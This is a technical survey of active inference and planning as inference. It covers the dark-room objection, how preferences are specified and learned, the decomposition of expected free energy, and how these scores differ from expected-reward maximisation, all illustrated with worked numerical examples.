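A reward function can be as simple to specify as a preferred outcome. A reward of 1 at the charger and 0 everywhere else sets the same goal as a distribution concentrated on the charger.

### The dark room objection

An agent that acts to avoid surprise should, it seems, find the most predictable place available and stay there. The 2009 answer was that hunger and thirst would eventually produce surprising states. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone reply that hunger in a dark room is perfectly predictable, since a person there can forecast getting hungrier and then dying. They are criticising predictive processing, a family of theories that includes active inference and holds that the mind's basic aim is to minimise prediction errors.

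The usual defence is that surprise depends on the agent's model. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, distinguish the entropy of sensations alone, which is low in a dark room, from their average surprise under a particular model, which may be high. For example, when the robot has run flat at the wrong end, its readings never change, so their entropy is zero. But under the β = 0.5 preferences, each reading of this state has a surprise of about 5.09 nats, against 0.09 for being charged. Animals that live in caves have different models, under which a dark room is unsurprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point about bats.

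This answers the question about behaviour but raises another about what the theory explains. In the 2012 paper, written as a conversation, Thornton presents a dilemma. If the agent may have any model at all, the claim that it minimises surprise is true by definition. If it has no substantive model, the claim has content but predicts that the agent will head for the dark room. Friston accepts the tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where creatures exist because they are fit and are fit because they exist. Sun and Firestone think this makes the theory too accommodating. They compare it to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticised as an explanation that would fit any behaviour.

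They also ask why a mismatch between prediction and reality should lead to action. A thirsty person who predicts drinking can remove the error by finding water or by dropping the prediction, and the second is often easier. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that the agent's response depends on precision, the confidence attached to each prediction. The agent treats a high-precision prediction as a goal and changes the world to fit it, but treats a low-precision one as a belief and revises it. They deny that goals and beliefs are essentially different. On their account, a hunger striker's social or ideological expectations have temporarily gained more precision than expectations about the body.

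Sun and Firestone respond in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that "optimistic" predictions are just predictions of what the agent desires, so the reply brings desires back under another name. They imagine a room with a drip and a thermostat that keep the body in perfect balance, and doubt anyone would stay there. Defenders could add friends and hikes to the list of expected states, but the list would then copy the person's desires. They also note that people try to prevent some of their predictions from coming true. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may carry less cash, whereas a self-fulfilling prediction ought to make them drink more.

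An agent that minimises expected free energy can handle that last case because it holds a forecast and a preference separately. It might forecast a 0.7 chance of drinking too much but have a preference of 0.05 for that outcome, so a plan that includes carrying less cash would score better. These two distributions, one for what the agent believes will happen and one for what it wants, are close to the belief and desire of ordinary psychology. Answering the objection this way therefore means giving up the more radical claim that prediction can replace desire.

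In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues give a different answer to the dark-room problem. They argue that an agent that minimises free energy over a long period must reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it will accept some surprise now to avoid more later. Sun and Firestone object that "long" could mean a day or a lifetime, and that a terminally ill person who takes a last exciting trip isn't improving any future predictions. There is a separate mathematical dispute about whether minimising free energy leads to information seeking. Even if it does, this explains why an agent would leave the room when it still has something to learn about the world outside, but not why it would then look for food or friends.

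*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) shows how the problem can arise in an artificial agent. If the designer sets the agent's preferences to whatever its world model predicts with most certainty, the agent favours actions that teach it little and stays where everything is predictable. The paper's remedy is to change a scaling parameter so that the agent seeks actions that should improve its model. The equations thus permit a dark-room agent, and the choice of preferences rules one out. For an engineer, this is no more troubling than a reinforcement learner that sits still because its reward was badly chosen. It is a bigger problem for a theory of the mind. The philosopher Colin Klein, commenting on the exchange, argues that such a theory has to describe how motivation actually works in a brain with limited space, speed and energy, and that fitting the behaviour isn't enough.

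### Where preferences come from

Most designers set preferences by hand. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* reports that researchers have paid little attention to how they should do this, and compares four ways in a grid world whose transition probabilities the agent has to learn. The agent prefers the goal either strongly (a hard goal) or less strongly (a soft goal), and each kind is tested with and without intermediate goals, a technique called goal shaping. In a corridor of five cells, a hard goal might have a probability of 0.96 on the last cell and 0.01 on each of the others. A shaped preference might rise steadily towards the last cell, from 0.04 through 0.08, 0.16 and 0.24 to 0.48. Agents with goal shaping performed best in the grid world but learned less about how the environment worked. A designer who knows the route can therefore save the agent some exploration, but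 the agent will have a poorer model to plan with if the goal later moves.

Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) note in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* that recent agents often used the final goal as their preference at every time step, although preferences for the near future should usually differ from those for the distant future. In the mountain car problem, for example, preferences that increase with closeness to the parking place discourage the car from backing up the opposite slope, which is the move that solves the problem.

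An agent can also acquire preferences from experience. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* attributes some preferences, such as the aversion to dehydration, to natural selection and others to learning. In Sajid and colleagues' scheme, an agent without a reward signal learns a distribution over the outcomes it encounters and comes to prefer those it has found it can reach. This changes the agent's goal, unlike learning which dock gives current.

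Suppose the robot starts with a count of 1 for "charged" and 1 for "stranded" and uses the counts as preferences. If it is then stranded eight times and charged once, its preference for being stranded rises to 9/11, or 0.82. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may settle into a niche that minimises reward from a reinforcement learning point of view. They regard this as a sign that value belongs to the agent. But anyone who needs the robot to stay charged has a reason to fix at least some of its preferences.

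Shin and colleagues instead have their agent learn preferences from expert demonstrations. It learns which observations to prefer given its current one, so its preferences can change along the route. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the log-preference as part of its reward, alongside a term for information. The method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. In their experiments, it performed about as well as established inverse reinforcement learning methods. It removes the need to write preferences by hand, but it requires demonstrations from someone who can already do the task.

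## Scoring an action: expected reward, probability of success and expected free energy

Once an agent has a world model and a goal, it needs a score for each action it could take. Two agents with the same model and goal can still choose differently if they calculate this score differently. For example, an agent might choose once between a safe action that always gives a reward of 1.2 and a risky action that gives 2 or 0 with equal chance. It then sees which outcome it got.

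An agent that maximises expected reward takes the safe action, because its expected reward is 1.2 and the risky action's is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. An agent that maximises its chance of the best outcome takes the risky action, because it gives a reward of 2 half the time and the safe action never does.

Verbal descriptions of active inference can blur these two aims. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, describe the goal-directed part of the score as making an agent act "to maximize the probability of its desires occurring in the future". Their formula averages the logarithms of the preferences, which favours the safe action, although the quoted wording suggests the risky one. The complete score also includes credit for information, which can make the risky action score higher. Phrases such as "maximising the likelihood of a preferred state" are therefore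 ambiguous, and readers need the formula to tell what the agent will do.

### The formula and its two splits

Active inference scores a plan by its expected free energy, G, where lower is better:

G(plan) = E[ln Q(s | plan) − ln P̃(o, s)]

Q(s | plan) is the agent's forecast of the state. P̃(o, s) is a version of the generative model that the designer has biased towards the agent's goals. The average runs over the states and observations that the agent predicts under the plan. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley build the biased model by multiplying C(o), the preference for an observation, by Q(s | o, plan), the belief the agent would hold after seeing it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which gives the form that Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, describes as the most common:

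G(plan) = −E[ln C(o)] − E[KL[Q(s | o, plan) ‖ Q(s | plan)]]

The average E[ln C(o)] is the pragmatic value, which is high when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The other average is the epistemic value, or expected information gain. Both are measured in nats, and β sets their relative weight.

The second split comes from Bayes' rule. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, start from the fact that an observation changes the probability of a state by the same factor as the state changes the probability of the observation:

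Q(s | o, plan) / Q(s | plan) = P(o | s) / Q(o | plan)

Taking logarithms and averaging turns the information gain into a difference between two entropies, with H standing for entropy:

information gain = H[Q(o | plan)] − E[H[P(o | s)]]

The first entropy is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will observe. The second is the part that would remain even if it knew the state, which comes from noise in the observations. Substituting this into the formula for G gives

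G(plan) = KL[Q(o | plan) ‖ C(o)] + E[H[P(o | s)]]

The divergence is the risk, and the expected noise is the ambiguity. Both splits give the same total.

In the gamble, for example, suppose the agent reads its outcome from a screen and has preferences about what the screen shows. With β = 1, these preferences are 0.63 for "2", 0.28 for "1.2" and 0.09 for "0". One screen is accurate. Another swaps 2 and 0 one time in five but always shows 1.2 correctly.

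| Screen | Action | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Safe | −1.26 | 0 | 1.26 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Accurate | Risky | −1.46 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Faulty | Safe | −1.26 | 0 | 1.26 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Faulty | Risky | −1.46 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 1.27 |

The agent takes the risky action when the screen is accurate but narrowly prefers the safe action when it is faulty, although the rewards and their probabilities are the same. Its choice changes because it gets less credit for finding out how the gamble ended. The faulty screen is worth 0.19 nats, the same as the corridor robot's first beacon reading, because both are right 80 per cent of the time about which of two equally likely possibilities is true. The formula gives them the same value even though the beacon informs the robot about a charger that was already there, while the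 gambler creates the uncertainty it then gets credit for resolving.

An agent that is still learning its transition or observation probabilities can also score actions by the information it expects to gain about those probabilities. This expected information is called novelty, and it lowers G in the same way. A further trip would have more novelty for a robot whose jamming estimate rests on two trips than for one whose estimate rests on twenty.

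### Risk over states and risk over observations

Some authors, including Da Costa and colleagues, measure risk over states, as KL[Q(s | plan) ‖ C(s)], and add the same ambiguity term. In a partially observed world, this is a different score from the one based on observations. Champion and colleagues prove that it is never lower, provided the preferences over observations follow from those over states. The gap between the two scores can differ from one plan to another, so minimising this upper bound doesn't necessarily minimise the expected free energy, although Champion and colleagues say it will.

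The robot in the earlier example has a current sensor that is wrong one time in ten, and preferences of 0.9 for being at the charger and 0.82 for detecting current. In this example, one plan is certain to reach the charger and another reaches it three times in four.

| Plan | Risk over states | Risk over observations |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to reach the charger | 0.105 | 0.025 |
| Reaches it with probability 0.75 | 0.092 | 0.042 |

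Both plans have an ambiguity of 0.33 nats, so the choice depends on risk. A robot that measures risk over states chooses the plan that fails a quarter of the time, because by this measure a 0.75 chance of charging is closer to its preferred probability of 0.9 than a certain charge is. A robot that measures risk over observations chooses the reliable plan. The two measures lead to different choices here even though the inference is exact, which is the condition under which Da Costa and colleagues treat them as interchangeable. They coincide when the agent observes the state directly.

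Champion and colleagues also show that a designer who wants to be able to use both versions cannot choose preferences over observations freely. Even a robot that was always at the charger would detect current only 90 per cent of the time. A preference of 0.95 for detecting current would therefore require a probability of 1.06 for being at the charger, which is impossible. The designer can avoid this by setting preferences over states and calculating the preferences over observations from them.

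### Expected reward inside the formula

When preferences come from rewards, the pragmatic value is β times the expected reward, minus the same constant for every action. An agent that used it alone would choose the same actions as a reward maximiser. According to Lanillos and colleagues, the pragmatic value is the only part of the expected free energy that reinforcement learning shares. They add that the match is closer for model-based reinforcement learning, where the agent also averages rewards over its own model's predictions, than for model-free reinforcement learning, where it averages over what actually happens to it.

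The epistemic value changes how the score varies with the agent's certainty, as well as the score's size. In a standard POMDP, as Wei explains, more certain beliefs generally have higher value, because an agent that knows more can choose better. Information gain instead shrinks as beliefs become more certain, because the agent has less left to learn. After the corridor robot has read "left" twice, a third reading is worth only 0.05 nats, about a quarter as much as the first. Wei warns that giving credit for information gain may distract an agent from collecting reward.

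If the agent sees the state directly, there is no ambiguity, and the information gain is simply the entropy of the predicted states. The formula reduces to

G(plan) = KL[Q(s | plan) ‖ C(s)] = −β E[R] − H[Q(s | plan)] + constant

In a fully observed world, minimising expected free energy differs from maximising expected reward only by this entropy term. In the gamble, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for the risky action and zero for the safe one. The safe action's expected reward is higher by 0.2, which counts as 0.2β nats. The agent therefore takes the risky action as long as 0.2β is less than ln 2, which means β below 3.47.

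| β | Preference for the outcome 2 | G, safe | G, risky | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 0.77 | Risky |
| 5 | 0.98 | 4.02 | 4.33 | Safe |

"Risk" is a misleading name for this divergence, because at β = 1 the agent chooses a gamble over a higher expected reward. When preferences are derived from rewards in this way, the entropy term can only favour actions with more varied outcomes. Da Costa and colleagues nevertheless connect minimising the divergence with risk-averse decisions in behavioural economics.

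How varied an action's outcomes are depends on how finely the designer divides them into states. Suppose the safe reward arrives in a box that is red or blue at random, and the designer makes these separate states with the same reward. The safe action now also has an entropy of 0.69 nats. At β = 1 the scores become 0.82 for safe and 1.02 for risky, so the colour has changed the decision even though it doesn't affect the reward. The decision would have stayed the same if the designer had divided the original preference of 0.28 equally between red and blue. It changed because the designer applied the conversion formula to each state separately, which gives an outcome more total preference when it is split into more states. Expected reward doesn't depend on how many states the outcome is split into.

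A similar problem arises over several steps. The exact score compares whole sequences of states, which takes a lot of computation, so Da Costa and colleagues describe a common approximation that adds up a separate divergence for each step. Suppose the gambler stays in its outcome for a second step and receives the same reward again. The single coin toss still has 0.69 nats of entropy, but the safe action's advantage doubles to 0.4β, so under the exact score the agent switches to the safe action at β = 1.73. The approximation counts the coin toss's entropy once at each step, which leaves the switch at 3.47. An agent that uses it therefore gambles when β is between 1.73 and 3.47, where the exact score favours the safe action.

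### What happens as preferences sharpen

Da Costa and colleagues state in their Lemma 14 that, as β grows without limit, every plan that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several plans tie for the highest expected reward, the agent chooses the one whose future states have the most entropy. The lemma assumes that the agent sees the state and knows the transition probabilities.

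The proof follows from the formula for a fully observed world. With a finite number of states and steps, the entropy term cannot exceed a fixed limit. Any difference in expected reward is multiplied by β, so it outweighs the entropy once β is large enough. When the rewards are close, β may have to be very large. If the safe action gave 1.01 instead of 1.2, the agent would gamble until β passed 69.

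Da Costa and colleagues explain the lemma as meaning that the agent chooses the plan that puts the most probability on reward-maximising states. The lemma doesn't prove this, and the gamble is a counterexample. At β = 5, the agent's preference for outcome 2 is 0.98, but it takes the safe action, which never produces that outcome. Raising β further brings the preference closer to 1 and makes the agent favour the safe action more strongly.

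The other outcomes explain this apparent paradox. As β grows, the preferences for 1.2 and 0 both approach zero, but at very different rates. For large β, the log-preference is about −0.8β for the outcome 1.2 and −2β for the outcome 0. The risky action has an even chance of scoring −2β or nearly zero, so it averages about −β, which is worse than −0.8β. Taking logarithms preserves the difference between the disappointing outcomes even when the preferences make both very unlikely.

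The explanation does work in Da Costa and colleagues' illustration, where the predicted states form a bell-shaped curve. The curve's width is the same for every plan, so the agent can only move its centre. Moving the centre to the best state raises both the expected reward and the probability of being near that state. An agent choosing between a certain reward of 1.2 and an uncertain reward of 2 can't improve both at once.

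A designer also cannot avoid taking the limit by giving outcome 2 a preference of exactly 1. Both actions sometimes lead to an outcome whose preference would then be zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, both actions would have an infinite G, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. The lemma instead takes the best plan at each finite β and then the limit of that choice as β grows.

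If the safe reward in the gamble falls to 1, the two actions have equal expected reward, and the rule for ties makes the agent take the risky one at every β. Da Costa and colleagues describe this preference for entropy as "leaving options open". That description fits a plan that leads to a junction from which the agent can go several ways, but it fits the gamble poorly because a coin decides the outcome and the agent has no further choice to make.

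The result also holds for POMDPs, provided the agent's inference is exact. The agent then breaks ties by choosing the plan with the highest entropy of future states minus the expected noise in the observations, so it favours varied outcomes that it can tell apart. These results apply to comparisons of whole plans, and policies that respond to observations need separate treatment.

### Expected utility as the chance of meeting a target

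The gamble seems to set expected reward against the probability of success. A result from decision theory shows that they can be the same thing, depending on what counts as success. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, begin with a utility function U that rises with the size of the prize and stays within fixed bounds. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 doesn't change any choices. A function that rises from 0 to 1 can also describe a random quantity, by giving the probability that the quantity is no larger than x. They call this random quantity V the benchmark. If it is independent of the prize X, then

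E[U(X)] = Σ P(X = x) P(V ≤ x) = P(X ≥ V)

Expected utility is therefore the probability that the prize is at least as good as the benchmark.

Dividing the gamble's rewards by 2 gives utilities of 0.6, 1 and 0. The matching benchmark is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The safe action meets it with probability 0.6 and the risky action with probability 0.5, so the actions rank in the same order as they do by expected reward. If the benchmark is always 2, the probabilities become 0 and 0.5, and the risky action scores higher. The two agents that disagreed at the start are therefore both maximising a probability of success, but one uses an uncertain benchmark while the other's is fixed at the best outcome.

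*Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) extends the result to choices based on subjective probabilities, using Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that satisfies these axioms may be maximising expected utility or its chance of meeting an uncertain target, and an observer cannot tell which from its choices.

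Attitudes to risk can also be understood as beliefs about the target. Someone who avoids gambles has a utility function that rises steeply at first and then flattens, which means they think the target is probably low and a modest certain prize will probably be enough. Someone whose target is probably close to their present wealth will be cautious about gains but take chances to avoid losses, a pattern that psychologists have often reported. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest several things the target might represent, including an uncertain threshold for ruin and a person's idea of a fair prize, but admit that none seems completely convincing.

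The equivalence requires the target to be independent of the outcome. Suppose the gambler wants to do at least as well as a neighbour who has taken the risky action. If the neighbour's result depends on a separate coin, the risky action succeeds with probability 0.75. If both results depend on the same coin, they always tie, so the risky action always succeeds. The gambler's own chances of 2 and 0 are the same in both cases, so no utility function of the prize alone can explain the difference. Bordley and LiCalzi give the more practical example of an investor whose target for returns depends on inflation. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that the equivalence can also fail when outcomes have several attributes, such as cost and safety.

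Utility in this sense is the probability U(x) that outcome x is good enough, so several outcomes can each have a utility near 1. A preference in active inference is also a probability, but C(x) is one outcome's share of a distribution, so raising it leaves less for the others. The success variable in control as inference is closer to a target, but the agent scores plans by the log-probability of success, which again leads to different choices.

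### Matching a distribution over time

Any preference distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be produced from rewards, by setting the reward of each outcome to the logarithm of its preferred probability, with β = 1. Lanillos and colleagues argue that preference distributions are a more flexible way to state goals than rewards, because the conversion from rewards produces only distributions of one exponential form. But every distribution without zero probabilities has that form, so if distributions can express more than rewards can, it is because of how the agent uses them.

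Suppose a robot guards two rooms and can stay or change rooms at each step. Its owner wants it to spend half its time in each. If one room has a higher reward, the robot earns the most by always staying there. If the rewards are equal, all behaviour earns the same total, including never leaving the room it starts in. So if each room has a fixed reward, an even split can't earn more than every alternative.

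This is because average reward is a weighted sum of the time shares, Σ d(s)R(s), where d(s) is the share of time in room s. It changes at a constant rate as time moves from one room to the other, so it is either highest when the robot spends all its time in one room or the same for every split. When C is (0.5, 0.5), the divergence KL[d ‖ C] is a curve that reaches its lowest point, zero, at an even split. It rises to 0.13 nats for a split of 75 to 25 and 0.69 nats if the robot never leaves one room.

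A convex MDP is a decision problem where the agent minimises a convex (bowl-shaped) function of these time shares. Ordinary reward maximisation is the special case where the function is a straight line. Other cases include matching how often an expert visits each state and exploring by visiting all states as evenly as possible. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning methods can solve such problems if the reward changes during training. One algorithm adjusts the reward to make overvisited states less attractive, while another learns to maximise the current reward. For the guard, the reward would fall in whichever room the guard had been visiting too much. The guard's average behaviour over training approaches the even split, even though no single reward in the sequence describes that goal.

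Milosevic and colleagues treat active inference as a convex MDP too. But the standard expected free energy does not make the guard robot divide its time between the rooms, because it compares C with the robot's forecast for each step, not with its time shares. If the robot's motors are reliable, every plan puts it in a known room at each step. The divergence is then 0.69 nats per step whether the robot alternates between the rooms or stays in one forever, so the score favours neither plan. The divergence could reach zero only through an action that left the robot's location to chance. To get an even split of time, the designer has to apply the divergence to the time shares.

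Rewards can also produce the even split if the state records the previous room as well as the present one. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for each change of room, which makes alternating the best policy. This policy is stricter than the owner's request, which would also allow a whole morning in one room and a whole afternoon in the other.

Reward maximisation and distribution matching coincide in a common way of fine-tuning language models. Developers train a new model π to maximise E[r] − λ KL[π ‖ π₀], where r is the reward for a response and the second term is a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from the original model π₀. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* (2022) that this is equivalent to minimising the divergence of π from a target distribution proportional to π₀(x) exp(r(x)/λ), where x is a response.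 Suppose the original model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1, and λ is 0.5. The target probabilities are then 0.55 and 0.45, whereas without the penalty the model would learn to give only the second answer. The quantity 1/λ has the same role as β. Unlike the gambler, who has only two actions, a language model sets the probabilities of its responses directly, so in principle it can match its target exactly.

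## Planning by assuming success, and the optimism it can cause

An agent can also choose an action by working backwards from its goal. It assumes it has succeeded, uses its world model to work out which actions probably led to that success, and takes one of them. Researchers call this planning as inference, because the agent finds its actions with the same rules of probability it uses to form beliefs. The method works well when nothing is left to chance, but it can make an agent count on luck when outcomes are partly random.

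### From an assumed success to an action

Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treats actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities. The agent updates these probabilities by assuming that it reaches the goal within a set number of steps. Toussaint, in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, compares this kind of planning with perception, where an agent infers states from observations.

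Suppose the corridor robot has had one reading of "left", so it believes with probability 0.8 that the charger is at the left end. It starts with a probability of 0.5 for driving each way, then assumes that it will end up charged. Bayes' rule gives

P(action | success) ∝ P(success | action) P(action)

The products are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for left and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for right, so the new probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

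The robot still has to turn these probabilities into a decision. If it takes the more probable action, its chance of reaching the charger is 0.8. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, its chance falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. It can improve on this by repeating the inference with the new probabilities as its starting point, which raises the probability of driving left to 0.94, then 0.98, and eventually almost to 1. Botvinick and Toussaint (2012), in *Planning as inference*, describe a version in which this repetition leads to the policy with the highest expected reward.

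To plan over several steps, the agent works backwards from the last one. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes this procedure for control as inference, which attaches a success variable to every step. The agent first records the probability of success for each state and action at the last step. At the step before, it multiplies the probability of succeeding now by the probability of succeeding later, averaged over the possible next states. When it reaches the present, it has the probability of succeeding at every remaining step given each available action, and it uses Bayes' rule to convert these into probabilities for the actions.

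### Counting on luck

Control as inference usually makes the probability of success proportional to exp(βR). In the gamble, the safe action gives 1.2 for certain and the risky one gives 2 or 0 with equal chance. With β = 1, and leaving out a constant that is the same for both actions, the log-probabilities of success are

safe: ln e^1.2 = 1.2

risky: ln (0.5 × e² + 0.5 × e⁰) = 1.43

The risky action therefore scores higher, although its expected reward is only 1. If each action starts with a probability of 0.5, assuming success raises the probability of the risky action to 0.56.

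The exponential causes this because it enlarges differences between good outcomes more than differences between bad ones. For small β, the score divided by β is roughly the expected reward plus β/2 times the variance of the reward. The risky action's variance is 1, so the variance term offsets its 0.2 shortfall in expected reward when β is about 0.4. The exact threshold is 0.41, and the safe action scores higher only when β is below it.

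Raising β therefore favours the risky action here, whereas with expected free energy a large β favours the safe one. An agent that assumes success takes the logarithm of an average instead of an average of logarithms, so when β is large it compares actions only by their chance of yielding 2.

Assuming success also changes what the agent believes about the coin. If the agent took the risky action and succeeded, the probability that the coin landed well is e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88. This is a reasonable conclusion after a success has happened, but assuming a future success does not make the coin more likely to land well. The distortion compounds over repeated actions. For five risky actions in a row, by assuming success, the agent assigns a probability of 0.53 to all five coins landing well, when the true figure is 0.03.

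The connection between the score and the altered coin is exact:

ln E[exp(βR)] = max over q of { β E_q[R] − KL[q ‖ P] }

P is the true probability distribution over outcomes, and q can be any other distribution. At β = 1, the best q for the risky action is the distorted coin, which gives the good side a probability of 0.88. Its average reward is 1.76, and subtracting a penalty of 0.33 nats for departing from a fair coin leaves 1.43. Levine describes the mistake as planning as if the agent could influence chance events in the world, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change.

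The score can penalise the risk of a disaster far too little. Suppose a third action gives a reward of 2 nine times in ten and −100 one time in ten. Its expected reward is −8.2, but its score at β = 1 is 1.89, the highest of the three. Making the disaster worse would hardly lower the score, because exp(−100) is already almost zero.

In a problem with several steps, the same error enters at every step. Write V(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s′) for the value of the next state. Bellman's recursion and the one that follows from assuming success are

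expected reward: V(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

assumed success: V(s, a) = R(s, a) + (1/β) ln E[exp(βV(s′))]

An exponential average replaces the mean, so one very good next state can outweigh several likely bad ones. If each action has only one possible next state, the two recursions are the same and this optimism does not arise.

### Making success proportional to reward

In *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, Toussaint and Storkey (2006) avoid the problem by making the probability of success rise linearly with reward, so that actions rank by expected reward. Dividing the gamble's rewards by 2 gives success probabilities of 0.6 for the safe action and 0.5 for the risky one, the same as for an uncertain target spread evenly between 0 and 2.

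Success now implies that the risky action's coin landed well with probability 1, so the agent's belief about the coin is more distorted than before. This does no harm, because the agent ranks actions by how probable they make success, and it calculates that probability by assuming the coin is fair. Optimistic beliefs about the future are therefore not enough to cause a bad choice. The choice also depends on how the agent converts rewards into probabilities of success.

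When rewards arrive at many different times, a single success variable has to represent their discounted sum. Toussaint and Storkey achieve this by imagining that the episode stops after a random number of steps T, with probability (1 − γ)γᵀ, and that only the reward at the last step counts. The probability of success is then exactly (1 − γ) times the expected discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, a guaranteed reward of 1 after two steps has a discounted value of 0.81, and the probability of stopping at that step is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081.

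This also removes the need to choose the number of steps in advance, as Attias had to. Toussaint and Storkey objected to that requirement and to Attias's use of the most probable action sequence, which may not have the highest expected reward. Their algorithm alternates between inferring the future under the current policy and improving the policy. With exact inference, it is effectively policy iteration, a standard method that repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy.

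Toussaint and Storkey tested their method on a maze of 100 by 100 cells in which walls were traps and actions had random effects a fifth of the time. It looked up the transition probabilities less often than standard methods did and found the same policy in the cells the agent was likely to visit. They caution against overstating this saving, because it came from ignoring places the agent was unlikely to reach from its known starting point, and the standard methods could be adapted to do the same.

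### Fixing the odds and removing the bonus for randomness

Levine keeps the exponential and corrects the inference instead. The agent looks for a distribution over futures that fits the assumption of success, but it may change only the probabilities of its own actions. The transition probabilities must stay as they are in the world model, so the recursion uses the mean again. In the formula for the coin, this forces q to equal P. The penalty for q differing from P is then zero, and the risky action scores its true expected reward of 1.

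The repaired agent's objective contains the entropy of its policy as well as expected reward, so it gets credit for acting unpredictably. In the gamble, it takes the safe action rather than the risky one with probability 0.55 at β = 1 and 0.88 at β = 10. Reinforcement learning researchers call this maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and often want the randomness, because it makes an agent try different actions.

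The credit can also distort decisions that involve no chance. An agent might have to choose between two rooms with ten buttons each. Every button in the first room gives a reward of 1. In the second room, one button gives 2 and the others give nothing, and the agent knows which one gives 2. To get the most reward, it should go to the second room. At β = 1, the maximum-entropy value is 1 + ln 10 = 3.30 for the first room and ln(e² + 9) = 2.80 for the second, so the agent prefers the first room, where it can press buttons at random without losing reward. It switches to the second room only when β exceeds ln 9 (about 2.2).

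*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) removes this credit. It notes that researchers have used "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Marginal inference adds up the probabilities of all actions and events compatible with success. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference finds the single most probable combination of actions and events. Marginal MAP finds the best fixed sequence of actions after averaging over events.

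MAP inference can select a much worse action when some actions can succeed in several ways. If one action succeeds through a single event of probability 0.4, and another through any of three mutually exclusive events of probability 0.3 each, MAP inference selects the first action, although the second succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

All these calculations maximise the sum of two terms. The first measures fit to the model and the rewards and is the same in each calculation, while the second is an entropy term that differs between them. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that finding the best policy needs its own entropy term, which includes uncertainty about each next state given the present state and action, but not uncertainty about actions. This term is the one used in marginal inference minus the policy's entropy, and that subtraction is the planning correction. With this correction,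 the two rooms in the example have values of 1 and 2.

Later papers present the correction as a way to remove the optimism. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, write that it essentially turns the inference into maximising expected reward. But in the theorem of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, the corrected objective is still the logarithm of an average exponential, and it becomes expected reward only as β approaches zero. In the gamble, the two repairs give different probabilities of taking the risky action, which the table lists for β = 1.

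| | Coin's odds can change | Coin's odds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for random actions | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| No credit for random actions | 1 | 0 |

The planning correction alone commits the agent more strongly to the wrong action, because the agent stops hedging but still plans with distorted odds for the coin. To choose the safe action every time, it needs either fixed odds or a β close to zero.

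Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared the types of inference on 5,000 small random problems with different amounts of noise. They calculated the older types exactly, but for planning they used value belief propagation, their own approximate algorithm. At high noise their algorithm chose better actions than all the older types, while at low noise exact MAP and marginal MAP did better. This fits their theory, in which MAP, marginal MAP and planning give the same answer when nothing is random.

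On six sets of tasks from a 2011 planning competition, the algorithm was competitive in the four that were nearly free of noise, and it clearly outperformed a strong marginal MAP planner in the other two. In those two, β was close to zero, so these results are evidence for planning by expected reward and not for the correction at ordinary values of β.

### Active inference as a set of entropy terms

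Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, extend the comparison to expected free energy. They start with the variational free energy of a world model multiplied by the agent's preferences, F = KL[q ‖ model × preferences], where q is now a distribution over future states, observations, actions and unknown parameters. Minimising F alone is marginal inference. Every other kind of planning adds entropy terms to F. The agent minimises the total, so a plus sign before an entropy term favours lower entropy and a minus sign favours higher entropy.

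The first correction, for planning, adds the policy's entropy, H[a | s], to F. If the transition and observation probabilities are fixed and no action is favoured in advance, F equals −E[ln C] − H[a | s] plus a constant, where C is the preference distribution. Adding the entropy therefore leaves only −E[ln C], the cross-entropy between predicted and preferred states. When the preferences come from rewards, minimising this is the same as maximising expected reward. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) had already written the planning correction this way.

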